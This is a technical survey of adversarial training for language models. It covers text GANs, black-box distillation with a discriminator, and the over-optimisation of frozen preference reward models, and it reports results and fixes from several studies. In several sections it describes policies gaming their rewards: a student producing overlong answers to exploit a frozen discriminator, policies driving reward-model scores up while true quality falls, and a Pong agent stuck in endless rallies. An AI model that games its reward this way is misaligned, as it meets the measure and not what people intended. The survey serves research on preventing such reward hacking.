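The oracle's score is seriously flawed as evidence because it rewards mode collapse. A generator that always produced the oracle's single most likely sequence would get the best possible score. The tests on real text are only partly better. Seventy experts on Chinese poetry judged whether poems were written by a person. They said yes for 54% of SeqGAN's poems, 42% of those from a generator trained with maximum likelihood, and 60% of the real ones. They saw 20 poems of each kind, which is enough to judge quality but not to notice that a generator repeats itself over thousands of poems.

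### Why the approach lost favour

Lowering the sampling temperature T of any language model can improve the quality of its text but reduce its variety. Sampling raises each word's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. If three words have probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 at T = 1, they have 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 at T = 0.5. Lower temperatures therefore produce fewer odd words and more repetition. A GAN that merely concentrates on safe sentences will therefore beat an ordinary language model sampled at T = 1 on quality, although the language model could also concentrate on safe sentences at a lower temperature.

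*Language GANs Falling Short* (Caccia et al., 2020) removed this advantage by testing each model at many temperatures and plotting quality against variety. The existing text GANs did not improve on maximum likelihood, and the best had stayed close to the maximum-likelihood model they started from. Their designers had often used few adversarial epochs or a small learning rate, so the discriminator could do little to change the generator. Semeniuta et al. had already reported in 2018 that, without pre-training, such models produced text little better than random.

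*Training Language GANs from Scratch* (de Masson d'Autume, Rosca and colleagues, 2019) gives another reason to distrust the earlier scores. A simple model, which chose each word based only on the previous four, scored 20.67 on BLEU-5, even though its sentences were very poor. Real news text scored almost the same, at 20.73.

There is also a mathematical reason why maximum likelihood is hard to beat. Suppose the policy's reward for a sentence is the ratio of its probability in human text, p, to its probability under the policy, π. The average policy gradient is then

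average over policy samples of [ (p/π) × ∇ log π ] = average over human text of [ ∇ log π ]

The right-hand side is the maximum-likelihood update. A perfect discriminator gives this ratio as D/(1 − D), so a policy rewarded that way would learn what it could have learned directly from the text, but with more noise. For example, a sentence that people write a thousand times as often as the policy does would earn a reward of 1,000, but the policy would rarely sample it. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues hoped that a learned discriminator would do better by generalising to sentences not in the training data.

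### What ScratchGAN needed

De Masson d'Autume and colleagues at DeepMind built ScratchGAN to test whether a discriminator could train a text generator without pre-training. They tried many losses, architectures and regularisers, most of which failed or made no real difference. They found that dense rewards, large batches and a regularised discriminator were necessary.

Dense rewards solve a problem at the start of training, when the generator writes nonsense. A discriminator that scores only whole sentences can then reject all of them with equal confidence, which is the saturation that Arjovsky and Bottou described. ScratchGAN's discriminator instead scores the sentence after each word. A first word such as "The" is as common in human text as in a bad imitation, so some rewards are informative from the beginning. This also takes less computation than SeqGAN's rollouts, because the discriminator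 scores every partial sentence in one pass.

The reward for each word is

reward = 2D − 1

which runs from −1 to 1 and is linear in D, like the clipped reward that Li and colleagues later recommended for classifiers. Large batches reduce the variance of the policy gradient. They are cheap here, because the generator can produce as many sentences as the designer wants without a robot or a human in the loop. For the discriminator, the team used dropout, weight decay and layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network.

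ScratchGAN roughly matched maximum likelihood on measures of its samples. On WikiText-103, a large collection of Wikipedia text, it did better on a measure that compares the meaning of real and generated sentences. It was much worse at predicting human text. On news sentences its perplexity was 154, against 42 for maximum likelihood and 5,725 for a random model, so it typically gave the real words less than a third of the probability that maximum likelihood did. The discriminator scores only what the policy generates, so the policy loses no reward directly if it never produces some good sentences.

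### What ColdGANs needed

Scialom, Dray and colleagues (2020), in *ColdGANs*, found that choosing words at random also makes training unstable. They took a summarisation model trained by maximum likelihood, generated summaries at several temperatures (T), and trained a separate discriminator on each set. The table shows the average probability each discriminator assigned to a text being human-written. At T = 0 the model always picks the most likely word, and at "very high" temperature the text is almost random.

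| Discriminator trained on | Human text | Summaries at T = 0 | Summaries at T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 0 | 0.79 | 0.17 | 0.84 |
| T = 1 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.23 |
| T = 0, T = 1 and very high | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

The second row describes the usual way to train a text GAN. A discriminator trained on ordinary samples rated the model's most likely summaries almost as highly as human ones. A policy could therefore raise its reward by becoming more deterministic. Deployed systems often search for the most probable output, so users see text close to these summaries. A discriminator trained on all the temperatures performed more evenly across them, but it recognised human text less well.

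Scialom and colleagues restricted the sampling. In the example above, the third word has a probability of 0.10 at T = 1 and about 0.0001 at T = 0.2. If such a word were an option at every position in a 20-word sentence, 88% of sentences would contain at least one at T = 1 and 0.25% at T = 0.2. Both the policy and the discriminator then learn from these cleaner samples. Because the samples no longer come from the policy itself, the method weights each one by its probability under the policy divided by its probability under the restricted sampling. This keeps the average gradient correct for a given discriminator. The best versions mixed low-temperature samples with samples from nucleus sampling, which leaves out the least likely words at each step.

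The tests started from T5-small, a pre-trained model with 60 million parameters. BLEU-4 and ROUGE-L both measure overlap with reference texts.

| Training | Questions, BLEU-4 | Summaries, ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 19.65 | 40.37 |
| GAN, ordinary sampling | 18.84 | 36.42 |
| GAN, T = 0.2 | 20.23 | 40.74 |
| GAN, T = 0.2 with nucleus sampling | 20.55 | 40.61 |

Restricted sampling helped summaries mainly by avoiding the drop of about four points that ordinary sampling caused, and it improved on the original score by only a few tenths. The result was at least repeatable, since the standard deviation of BLEU-4 for the best version stayed below 0.09 over ten runs. When three people rated questions from a larger model, the discriminator's reward raised fluency from 3.80 to 4.36 out of 5, above the 3.66 for questions written by people, but answerability fell from 4.11 to 4.01.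 This is plausible because the reward measures how human a question looks, with no separate check that it has an answer.

### Generative Adversarial Distillation

Distillation trains a small model, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. If the teacher is a commercial model, the student's developer usually sees only its text and not its word probabilities. The simplest method is to fine-tune the student on the teacher's answers, but the student then never practises on its own. Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, brought back the discriminator to solve this. Their method, Generative Adversarial Distillation or GAD, treats the teacher's answers as the demonstrations and the student as the policy:

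1. The designers collect one answer from the teacher, GPT-5-Chat, to each of 200,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations.
2. They make the discriminator by copying the student and adding a layer that outputs a single score for a prompt and answer.
3. In a warm-up lasting one pass through the data, the student learns to reproduce the teacher's answers, while the discriminator learns to score them above the student's.
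4. The student then writes eight answers to each prompt, and the discriminator scores them.
5. GRPO updates the student, with a KL penalty whose β is only 0.001.
6. The discriminator takes a step on the new answers, each paired with the teacher's answer to the same prompt, and the loop returns to step 4 for two more passes through the data.

The discriminator's loss in steps 3 and 6 is the Bradley–Terry loss used in preference models, with the teacher's answer always treated as the preferred one. A 3-billion-parameter student did better with this loss than with the usual cross-entropy loss, scoring 48.9 rather than 47.9.

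GPT-4o marked both the student's answer and its own reference answer to produce these scores. A score of 50 means the two answers received equal marks. The table covers the held-out conversations, on which the teacher scored 51.7.

| Student | Before training | Fine-tuning only | GAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
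| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 |

On three other sets of prompts, fine-tuning sometimes made the students worse, while GAD always improved them. Human judges also preferred GAD's answers more than half the time in almost every comparison.

The warm-up mattered for both models. Skipping the student's warm-up lowered the 7-billion-parameter student's score from 50.8 to 49.7, which Chi and colleagues attribute to a discriminator that could too easily tell the two sources apart. Skipping the discriminator's warm-up lowered the score to 49.0, slightly below plain fine-tuning. In that case, the warmed-up student faced an untrained discriminator and learned almost nothing more. Larger discriminators also lowered scores. Doubling the discriminator's size to 14 billion parameters reduced the same student's score to 50.5, and pairing a 3-billion-parameter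 student with a 7-billion-parameter discriminator reduced that student's score by 1.1 points.

The most important comparison for stability was between a frozen discriminator and one trained alongside the student. Chi and colleagues fine-tuned a student for one pass, trained a discriminator on its answers for two passes, and then froze the discriminator while training the student with GRPO. After about 300 steps, the student had learned to exploit the discriminator, with answers of up to 1,300 tokens, compared with an average of 329 for the teacher. The team saw no such behaviour with the co-trained discriminator. The two-action example in the theory section predicts this difference.

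Chi and colleagues describe GAD as stable over thousands of steps. Training ran for about 2,400 steps, of which roughly 1,600 were adversarial. They saved the student every 50 steps and reported the version with the best GPT-4o score among those whose answers had an acceptable length. A run whose answers later grew too long could still produce a good score, so the table of scores is not evidence of stability, and the claim depends on the training curves.

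The co-trained students had a milder form of the same problem. The 14-billion-parameter student's answers averaged 439 tokens, up from 322 before training and a third longer than the teacher's. Its answers became longer on all four sets of prompts, although Chi and colleagues say that GAD preserves the student's original lengths. If GPT-4o favours longer answers, as language-model judges often do, some of the gain may be due to length.

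### Mistakes that drop out of the training data

Two papers from 2026 found weaknesses in GAD's reward even in runs that did not collapse. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, 2026) traces the reward's volatility to GAD's practice of training the discriminator only on the latest student's answers. When the student stops making a mistake, examples of it disappear from the data, and the discriminator may no longer penalise the mistake if it returns.

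Ma and colleagues proved that the best score under the Bradley–Terry loss is again a log density ratio, plus a constant that depends only on the prompt:

score = log( teacher's probability / probability in the discriminator's negative examples )

Their remedy changes the denominator by drawing half of each discriminator batch from a pool of older comparisons, while GRPO still trains the student only on fresh answers. Ma and colleagues illustrate this with the same numbers as the two-action example in the theory section. The teacher gives type A answers 80% of the time and the current student gives them 20% of the time, with the rest being type B. Without the pool, the discriminator's scores for A and B differ by 2.77. If recent versions of the student gave each type half the time, the mixed student answers would be 35% A and 65% B, and the difference would shrink to 2.01.

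In this example the smaller gap would not affect GRPO, because dividing by the group's spread restores the same advantages. As Ma and colleagues acknowledge, pooling matters only if it changes the order of the scores or their relative spacing. That takes at least three types of answer. The next table uses invented numbers for a student that has just switched from making up facts to refusing to answer.

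| Answer | Teacher | Current student | Pool | Score without pool | Score with pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Made up | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 2.30 | −0.94 |
| Refusal | 0.10 | 0.49 | 0.10 | −1.59 | −1.08 |

With the pool, the correct answer scores highest, but without it the made-up answer does, because the teacher gives that answer ten times as often as the current student does. Rewarding the made-up answer most is right for exact imitation, but a large policy update could return the student to its earlier behavior.

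The pool also introduces an error. If the student in the two-type example reaches the teacher's 0.8 while the pool is still half A and half B, A scores 0.77 above B when the gap should be zero, so the student overshoots. Ma and colleagues proved that pooling makes the reward more accurate if it reduces the variance by more than the square of the bias it adds, but they assumed this condition without showing that it holds in training. The overshoot should be small in their experiments because the pool covers only the last 16 steps. But the student changes little over those steps, so some of the benefit may come from showing the discriminator a wider range of prompts.

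The team trained two students, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, with three random seeds each, and gave pooling and GAD the same number of discriminator examples. Three language models judged the answers on four sets of prompts. Pooling raised the average score by 1.0 to 2.0 points over GAD and scored higher in all 24 comparisons, though these share prompts and reference answers, so they are weaker evidence than 24 independent tests. GAD also did worse than in its original paper. With one judge, it averaged 42.6 for the Qwen student, compared with 42.5 for plain fine-tuning.

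Ma and colleagues also measured how often the discriminator scored the teacher's answer above a fresh one from the student. With GAD, this accuracy fell below 0.5 in six of 748 updates, so the reward briefly favoured the student's answers. This was less than 1% of updates, so GAD's reward was rarely volatile by this measure. With the pool, accuracy fell below 0.5 only once, and its standard deviation was 0.068, compared with 0.087 for GAD. Mean accuracy was at least 0.89 with both methods, so the discriminator could still usually tell the student's answers from the teacher's. These figures come from a single run of each method, and the team calls them descriptive.

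### Scores that are too close together

Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation*, found a mismatch between the discriminator's loss and GRPO. The loss compares the student's answers with the teacher's, but GRPO compares the student's answers with each other. For one prompt, the loss is

average over the student's answers of log( 1 + e^(student's score − teacher's score) )

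This function curves upwards, so for a given average student score, the loss is lowest when all the student's answers have the same score. Suppose the teacher's answer scores 3 and two student answers average 1. The loss is 0.127 if both score 1, and 0.181 if one scores 2 and the other 0. The discriminator can therefore lower its loss by giving the student's answers similar scores even when their quality differs, but GRPO learns only from the differences between those scores.

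This seems to contradict the result of Ma and colleagues, in which the best scores differ from answer to answer. Their result assumes that teacher and student can both produce every answer. Under that assumption, a type of answer that the teacher often gives also appears on the winning side, which raises its score. In practice there is one teacher answer per prompt, and no long student answer will match it word for word. The discriminator can rank the student's answers only by generalising from other teacher answers that resemble them, while every prompt pushes the scores towards being equal.

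GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores, which magnifies errors in the scores when they are close together. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 and the real differences have a spread of 1, the advantages are off by about 0.1. If the real spread is only 0.1, they are off by about 1, which is as large as the advantages themselves.

Cui and colleagues counted how often this happens in a 1,500-step run with a 3-billion-parameter student. They called a group of eight answers flat if the standard deviation of its scores was less than 0.15 times that of all scores in the same step.

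| Part of training | Flat groups with GAD | Flat groups with the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| First 500 steps | 8.57% | 1.28% |
| Middle 500 steps | 8.69% | 1.90% |
| Last 500 steps | 8.48% | 1.86% |

With a looser limit of 0.25, GAD's share of flat groups rose to about 15% and the other column did not change. GAD's share hardly changed during the run, so flat groups are a steady source of noise rather than a warning of collapse.

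The remedy, called GRGC, has two parts. The first adds a term to the discriminator's loss that pulls the eight scores towards the pattern of a normal distribution around their mean, from about 1.5 below it to 1.5 above. The second gives the highest and lowest scores more weight by raising each normalised score to the power 1.5 while keeping its sign, so that 0.5 becomes 0.35 and 2 becomes 2.83. On the conversation prompts, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen student scored 50.2 with GRGC and 48.4 with GAD. The smallest model, a 1-billion-parameter Llama, scored 44.7 with GRGC. With GAD it had scored 42.6, which was lower than the 43.0 from plain fine-tuning.

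However, a wider spread of scores does not necessarily reflect real differences in quality. With the remedy, the only flat groups left were those with eight identical answers, and every other group had a spread of at least 0.81 on the same scale. Eight different answers of equal quality should have nearly equal scores, but the new loss term trains the discriminator to rank them anyway. This may be why the first part of the remedy, used alone, lowered the Qwen student's score from 48.4 to 47.5 after one adversarial epoch. After two epochs, it raised the score from 48.5 to 49.6. Cui and colleagues instead attribute the early drop to a lack of separation between the best answers. Leaving out GRPO's division would also stop small errors from growing, without training the discriminator to find differences that may not exist, but flat groups would then contribute little to training.

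### Rewards for reasoning

A discriminator that sees only teacher and student text can learn to tell them apart by style. This matters most for reasoning, where a wrong solution can look just like a right one. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) adapts AIRL to written solutions and changes the discriminator's labels to avoid this reliance on style. The positive examples are the expert's solutions and any solution by the policy that reaches the expert's answer. The negative examples are the policy's other solutions and copies of the expert's solutions with errors added, such as a changed number or a flipped sign.

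On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a 3-billion-parameter model solved 31% when the labels recorded only who wrote the solution and 56% when they took account of the answer. The new labels also raised the reward's correlation with correctness from 0.18 to 0.47, and the added errors raised it further to 0.54.

The training needed several safeguards. The team warmed up the discriminator for 250 steps, then updated it three times for every policy update, because a single update left it undertrained and its rewards noisy. They drew the discriminator's examples from a replay buffer of the 50 most recent batches and clipped the reward for each token.

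Accuracy fell when the discriminator gave scores more often. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 86% of the GSM8K problems with one score at the end of each solution, 79% with a score every 15 tokens, and 38% with a score for every token. Fine-tuning on the expert's solutions reached 70%. In some runs with frequent scores, the learned reward rose while accuracy did not, so co-training had not prevented over-optimisation.

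Across three models and three sets of questions, the best version of the method beat fine-tuning in seven of nine cases. Fanconi and colleagues describe it as needing no external verifier, but it already uses a fixed check when it compares the policy's answer with the expert's. When they used correct answers directly as a verifiable reward, the models did better than with the learned reward in all nine cases. The learned reward has other uses, such as choosing among several solutions when no answer is known.

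### Matching the remedies to the causes

| Cause | Remedy | Used by |
|---|---|---|
| Every sample looks obviously fake, so the scores barely differ | Scores for partial sentences, or fine-tuning the policy first | de Masson d'Autume and colleagues; Chi and colleagues |
| The discriminator lags behind the policy | Discriminator warm-up and extra updates | Yu and colleagues; Chi and colleagues; Fanconi and colleagues |
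| Unlikely words lead to texts that the discriminator judges badly | Low-temperature and nucleus sampling | Scialom and colleagues |
| The discriminator sees only the latest output | Replay of older samples | Scialom and colleagues; Ma and colleagues; Fanconi and colleagues |
| GRPO magnifies errors in nearly equal scores | A loss term for spread | Cui and colleagues |
| The discriminator recognises style | Labels based on answers | Fanconi and colleagues |

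The evidence for replaying older output to the discriminator varies with how much is replayed. ColdGANs took 1% of the discriminator's examples from earlier versions of the policy to keep the two models from cycling, since the discriminators were slightly worse at recognising older output. This replay had no clear benefit, as removing it changed BLEU-4 for question generation from 20.55 to 20.52 and raised the simpler BLEU-1. Ma and colleagues replaced half of each batch with replayed examples and gained a point or more. Fanconi and colleagues did not test their replay buffer separately.

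The team tested clipping token rewards on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The model solved 58% of the problems with no clipping, 57% with rewards limited to between −1 and 1, and 52% with limits of −10 and 10. Because there was no consistent trend, the team concluded that clipping was of secondary importance. GRPO may make clipping redundant. In a group of eight, no advantage can exceed 2.65 however extreme the raw score, so a single extreme reward can't cause an enormous update. Clipping matters more when the algorithm uses raw rewards.

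ScratchGAN needed a reward for every word, while the reasoning models did best with one reward per solution. This is partly because ScratchGAN began with random text, so rewards for whole sentences gave it nothing to learn from, whereas an instruction-trained model already solves some problems and fails others. ScratchGAN's labels are also correct at each word, because every prefix of a generated sentence is itself generated. In contrast, a wrong solution may contain ten correct steps before its first mistake, and a discriminator that scores every token learns to count all ten as wrong.

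Large batches, which ScratchGAN also needed, reduce only sampling noise. When Cui and colleagues doubled the number of prompts per update for GAD's 1-billion-parameter student, the share of flat groups fell from 7.98% to 7.92% and the score fell from 42.6 to 42.3. Doubling the number of answers per prompt had little more effect, giving 6.83% flat groups and a score of 42.7.

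## Experiments on preference reward models, frozen and updated

A discriminator is easy to keep training because every new sample from the policy comes with its label. Updating a preference model takes human time, since someone has to compare the new answers. Designers of chat assistants have mostly avoided this work by freezing the reward model, although the experiment that made preference-based training popular kept updating it.

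### From updated to frozen reward models

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari players using people's comparisons of video clips lasting one or two seconds. While the policy learned from the predicted reward, people compared clips of its recent behaviour, and the reward model trained on all the comparisons collected so far. With 700 comparisons, the robots did nearly as well on average as robots trained on the true reward, but their training was less stable and varied more between runs. Atari was harder, even with 5,500 comparisons.

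The team also tried collecting all the comparisons at the start of training, with poor results. A reward model trained only on early behaviour captures part of the true reward, and the policy then maximises that part. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies of repeated moves. The comparisons in this test came from a program with access to the true score, so human error can't explain the failure.

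InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 instruction-following model, popularised training against a frozen reward model, the method described in the first section. A language model starts out behaving much better than a Pong agent that plays at random, so comparisons collected early should cover more of its later behaviour. But training still moves the policy away from the answers that people compared, and it was unclear how far it could move before quality fell.

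### A gold model in place of people

To find out, researchers have to measure true quality at many points in training and for many reward models, which would take a huge number of human labels. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a "gold" reward model, the 6-billion-parameter one from InstructGPT, and treated its score as the truth:

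1. A policy writes pairs of answers to prompts.
2. The gold model scores both answers, and the higher score marks the preferred one. The team made 100,000 such comparisons and kept 10% for testing.
3. A smaller reward model, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, learns from the comparisons and stays frozen afterwards.
4. The policy optimises the small model's score while the researchers track the gold score.

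For step 4 they used either PPO or best-of-n sampling, which samples n answers from the policy and keeps the one with the highest score. Best-of-n involves no training, and its KL divergence from the original policy is log n − (n − 1)/n, or 5.9 for n = 1,000.

With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two simple curves fitted the gold score:

best-of-n: gold score = d (α − β d)
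reinforcement learning: gold score = d (α − β log d)

Here α sets the early gain and β, which is not the weight of the KL penalty, sets how fast exploitation erodes it. The gold score peaks where the derivative is zero, at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. If α is 1 and β is 0.4, the gold score under reinforcement learning peaks at 1.79 when the KL divergence is 20 and returns to zero at 148. If β is 0.35 instead, the peak rises to 2.24 and moves to a KL divergence of 41, so a small reduction in β roughly doubles the KL divergence the policy can reach before the gold score starts to fall.

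Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it still held when they tested it up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning curve can't be right very close to zero, because its slope there is infinite.

Larger reward models helped mainly by lowering β, while α hardly changed under reinforcement learning. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Above that, more comparisons raised the gold score. Quadrupling their number helped substantially, but training for four passes over the same comparisons made no difference. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

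The KL penalty, though widely used, raised the reward model's score at a given KL divergence but left the gold score unchanged. The policy followed the same curve of gold score against KL divergence and stopped earlier, so stopping training early would have worked as well. Gao and colleagues cautioned that this result could depend on their settings.

They also worked out what kind of error could cause the decline. If the reward model's score is true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, then

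expected gain in quality = gain in score × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

With a variance of 1 for quality and 0.25 for noise, each extra point of score brings 0.8 points of quality, so quality rises more slowly than the score but never falls. The team therefore attributed most of the decline to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, a reward model may learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length well after it stops helping. Kwa and colleagues also assumed independent errors in their proofs, and came to doubt that assumption for a similar reason.

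### Later tests of the curves

The same curve appears without a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examines methods that train the policy directly on preference pairs. The formula from reinforcement learning fitted GPT-4's verdicts, used in place of a gold score, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A fixed set of preferences may therefore be enough to cause over-optimisation, with or without a separate reward model.

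Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, each possible answer has a gold score drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. They proved that

gain ≤ σ √( 2 × min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

where K is the KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of answers relevant to a given prompt. The part with M has a simple explanation. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and nothing is known about the rest, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of the relevant answers among those 2M. The maximum of many normal draws grows very slowly. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling from 3.8σ to 5.2σ. At 300,000, a KL divergence above about 13 can't raise it further.

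Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The peak gold score closely followed the square root of log M, with an R² of 0.992 for the smallest reward model and noiseless labels. Plain log M fitted almost as well, at 0.990, and slightly better when the labels were noisy. The data clearly rule out only faster growth, such as a gain proportional to M or its square root. The team added comparisons by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts. Some of the measured benefit of more data may therefore come from more varied prompts. They optimised by best-of-n and by reweighting sampled answers, without training a policy.

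### How well a gold model stands in for people

Real annotators disagree with each other on at least a quarter of comparisons, while the gold model of Gao and colleagues always gave consistent labels. Random disagreement does not change the results much. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) reversed 25% of the labels and still found over-optimisation. In the noisy runs of Aouad and colleagues, where 33.6% of labels differed from the noiseless ones, the peak score grew with data much as it did without noise.

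Systematic mistakes are a bigger problem. People may prefer an answer that only looks right, as the raters in an early robotics experiment did when they rewarded a hand that only appeared to grasp a ball. If the gold model has learned such preferences, a policy that exploits them gets a high gold score. The experiments then measure the gap between the small reward model and the gold model, but not the gap between the gold model and what people want. The models in Gao and colleagues' study also shared an architecture and setting, so their errors may be more alike than those of a reward model and a person. Both problems would make over-optimisation look milder than it is.

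Christiano and colleagues compared human and synthetic labels. On most Atari games, human labels did about as well as synthetic ones or slightly worse, often performing similarly to 40% fewer synthetic labels. On the simulated ant, human labels did better, apparently because people were instructed to prefer an upright robot. Each task had only one run with human labels, so the comparison is rough.

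Lambert's RLHF Book describes the same pattern in practice, with the training reward still climbing as scores on other evaluations peak and then decline. The shape of the curve therefore seems to carry over to real systems. The KL divergence at which quality peaks is much less likely to carry over, so a designer shouldn't take it from a gold-model experiment. Gold models are most useful for comparing remedies, since every remedy is scored by the same substitute for human judgement.

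### Making a frozen model harder to exploit

One remedy is to train several reward models and distrust answers on which they disagree. Coste and colleagues trained five on the same data, varying only the random seed. They compared three ways of combining the scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus λ times the variance.

Suppose an honest answer scores 1.2 on all five models, while an exploit scores 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1 on four of them and a mistaken 4.0 on the fifth.

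| Combination | Honest answer | Exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Lowest score | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Average minus 0.5 × variance | 1.2 | 0.88 |

Averaging still favours the exploit. The other two methods don't, but they would if all five models scored the exploit too highly. That is a real possibility because they start from the same pretrained network and learn from the same comparisons.

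In best-of-n sampling, the two cautious combinations showed no over-optimisation, with or without label noise, while taking the average led to over-optimisation when labels were noisy. With PPO, which moves the policy much further, the cautious combinations reduced over-optimisation but did not remove it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 removed it without noticeably reducing quality. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which lowered the final gold score. The KL penalty may therefore be more useful with an ensemble than Gao and colleagues' result for single models implies.

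Another approach is to give the reward model far more training before using any human preferences. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced POLAR, which takes two answers to one prompt from the same language model, A₁ and A₂, and an answer B from a different one. The reward model scores pairs of answers, and the Bradley–Terry loss trains it to score A₁ with A₂ higher than A₁ with B. The reward model learns to recognise when two answers come from the same language model. Many language models can supply the answers, so this stage needs no human labels. People then rank three answers to each prompt, and a second round of training teaches the reward model to score the best answer with the second-best higher than the best with the worst. During reinforcement learning, the reward model stays fixed and scores how closely the policy's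 answer resembles a reference answer.

The 7-billion-parameter version of POLAR agreed with preference labels on 81.0% of science and technical comparisons, against 54.8% for an earlier model. Training on POLAR's rewards raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's average on 20 benchmarks from 47.4% to 56.3%. A more accurate reward model should be safer to optimise for longer, as Gao and colleagues found for reward models that were larger or trained on more data. But accuracy on a fixed set of answers is weak evidence that a reward model will hold up when training pushes a policy towards its errors, as the Cooper experiment below shows.

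### Collecting new preferences between rounds

In iterated training, designers freeze the reward model while the policy learns, then collect comparisons of the new policy's answers, train a new reward model and start again. Gao and colleagues used their curve to predict the benefit. If k rounds each cover an equal part of the distance d, and α and β stay the same, the final gold score rises by

β d log k

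The second round adds 0.69βd, the third 0.41βd and the fourth 0.29βd. Each round helps less than the last.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran the experiment with a 410-million-parameter policy, a 7-billion-parameter gold model and new comparisons on 1,000 prompts each round. Over four rounds, the reward model's score and the gold score moved closer together. Gains shrank after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained in every version.

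Training each reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked best. Part of the advantage comes from having more data, because the fourth reward model then has four times as much as the first. Another version used only the latest round's data, which kept the amount constant and so better tests the effect of fresh comparisons. In that version, gold scores turned negative beyond a KL divergence of about 200 in the first round, but stayed positive by the fourth. The source of the comparisons therefore matters as well as their number. The rule of Aouad and colleagues doesn't cover this, because it assumes that designers choose the pairs without knowing anything about the rewards.

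The policy's starting point in each round mattered just as much. Restarting from the original fine-tuned model was most reliable. When each round continued from the previous policy, the average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds, even though the reward model kept getting new data. By then the policy's outputs had become so uniform that it had little left to learn from. Gao and colleagues' formula assumes that rounds build on each other and that each covers only a short distance, whereas Wolf and colleagues ran every round for 6,000 PPO steps, long enough to go past the peak gold score. A better reward model can prevent over-optimisation, but it often can't restore a policy that has already collapsed.

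Combining the reward models from different rounds helped little when they had 70 million parameters. When they had 160 million, using their average or lowest score worked nearly as well by the fourth round as pooling all the data.

### Cooper: updates from a fixed check

For mathematics, a fixed check can provide labels at every step. Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025) used one in *Cooper* to keep a reward model up to date. The reward model has 1.5 billion parameters and predicts whether a solution is correct, given the question and a reference answer. They first trained it on 58,700 solutions from 11 language models, keeping only those on which a rule-based checker and a language-model judge agreed.

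The checker is reliable when it accepts a solution but rejects many good ones. On a benchmark, 345 of the 360 solutions it accepted were correct (96%), but it accepted only 345 of the 549 correct solutions (63%), usually because it couldn't read the format of the others. Cooper therefore uses the reward model to score solutions and the checker to supply correct examples:

1. The policy writes 16 solutions to a problem, and the reward model scores them.
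2. GRPO updates the policy.
3. The system picks at random one solution that the checker accepts.
4. A language model rewrites it so that it ends in a wrong answer, and repeats the attempt until the checker rejects the result.
5. The reward model takes a Bradley–Terry step that raises the correct solution's score above the altered one's.

If no valid pair is found, the reward model skips that problem. Step 4 relies on the checker's rejections, which are its weakest point, since 204 of the 738 solutions it rejected on the benchmark were correct. But the rewriting model has been told to introduce an error, so most of the altered solutions are probably wrong.

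The team compared Cooper with the checker alone and with the same reward model left frozen. The table gives average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems, calculated from the individual scores. (For Qwen, the paper prints averages of 54.9 before training and 38.9 with the frozen model, which don't match those scores.)

| Reward | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | Llama 3.2, 1 billion |
|---|---|---|
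| Before training | 54.6 | 38.5 |
| Checker alone | 57.5 | 42.2 |
| Frozen reward model | 29.2 | 24.8 |
| Cooper | 58.0 | 42.7 |

With the frozen reward model, accuracy on one test set began to collapse around step 120, just as the training reward jumped to nearly 1. Cooper's reward stayed around 0.5, and its accuracy kept improving.

The frozen model scored 89.4% on the benchmark, higher than checkers with up to 9 billion parameters. During Cooper's training, the updated model's benchmark accuracy stayed within half a point of 89.7%. The two reward models had almost the same accuracy but led to opposite outcomes, because the benchmark doesn't contain the answers that a policy finds as it is trained to raise its score. POLAR's accuracy figures have the same limitation.

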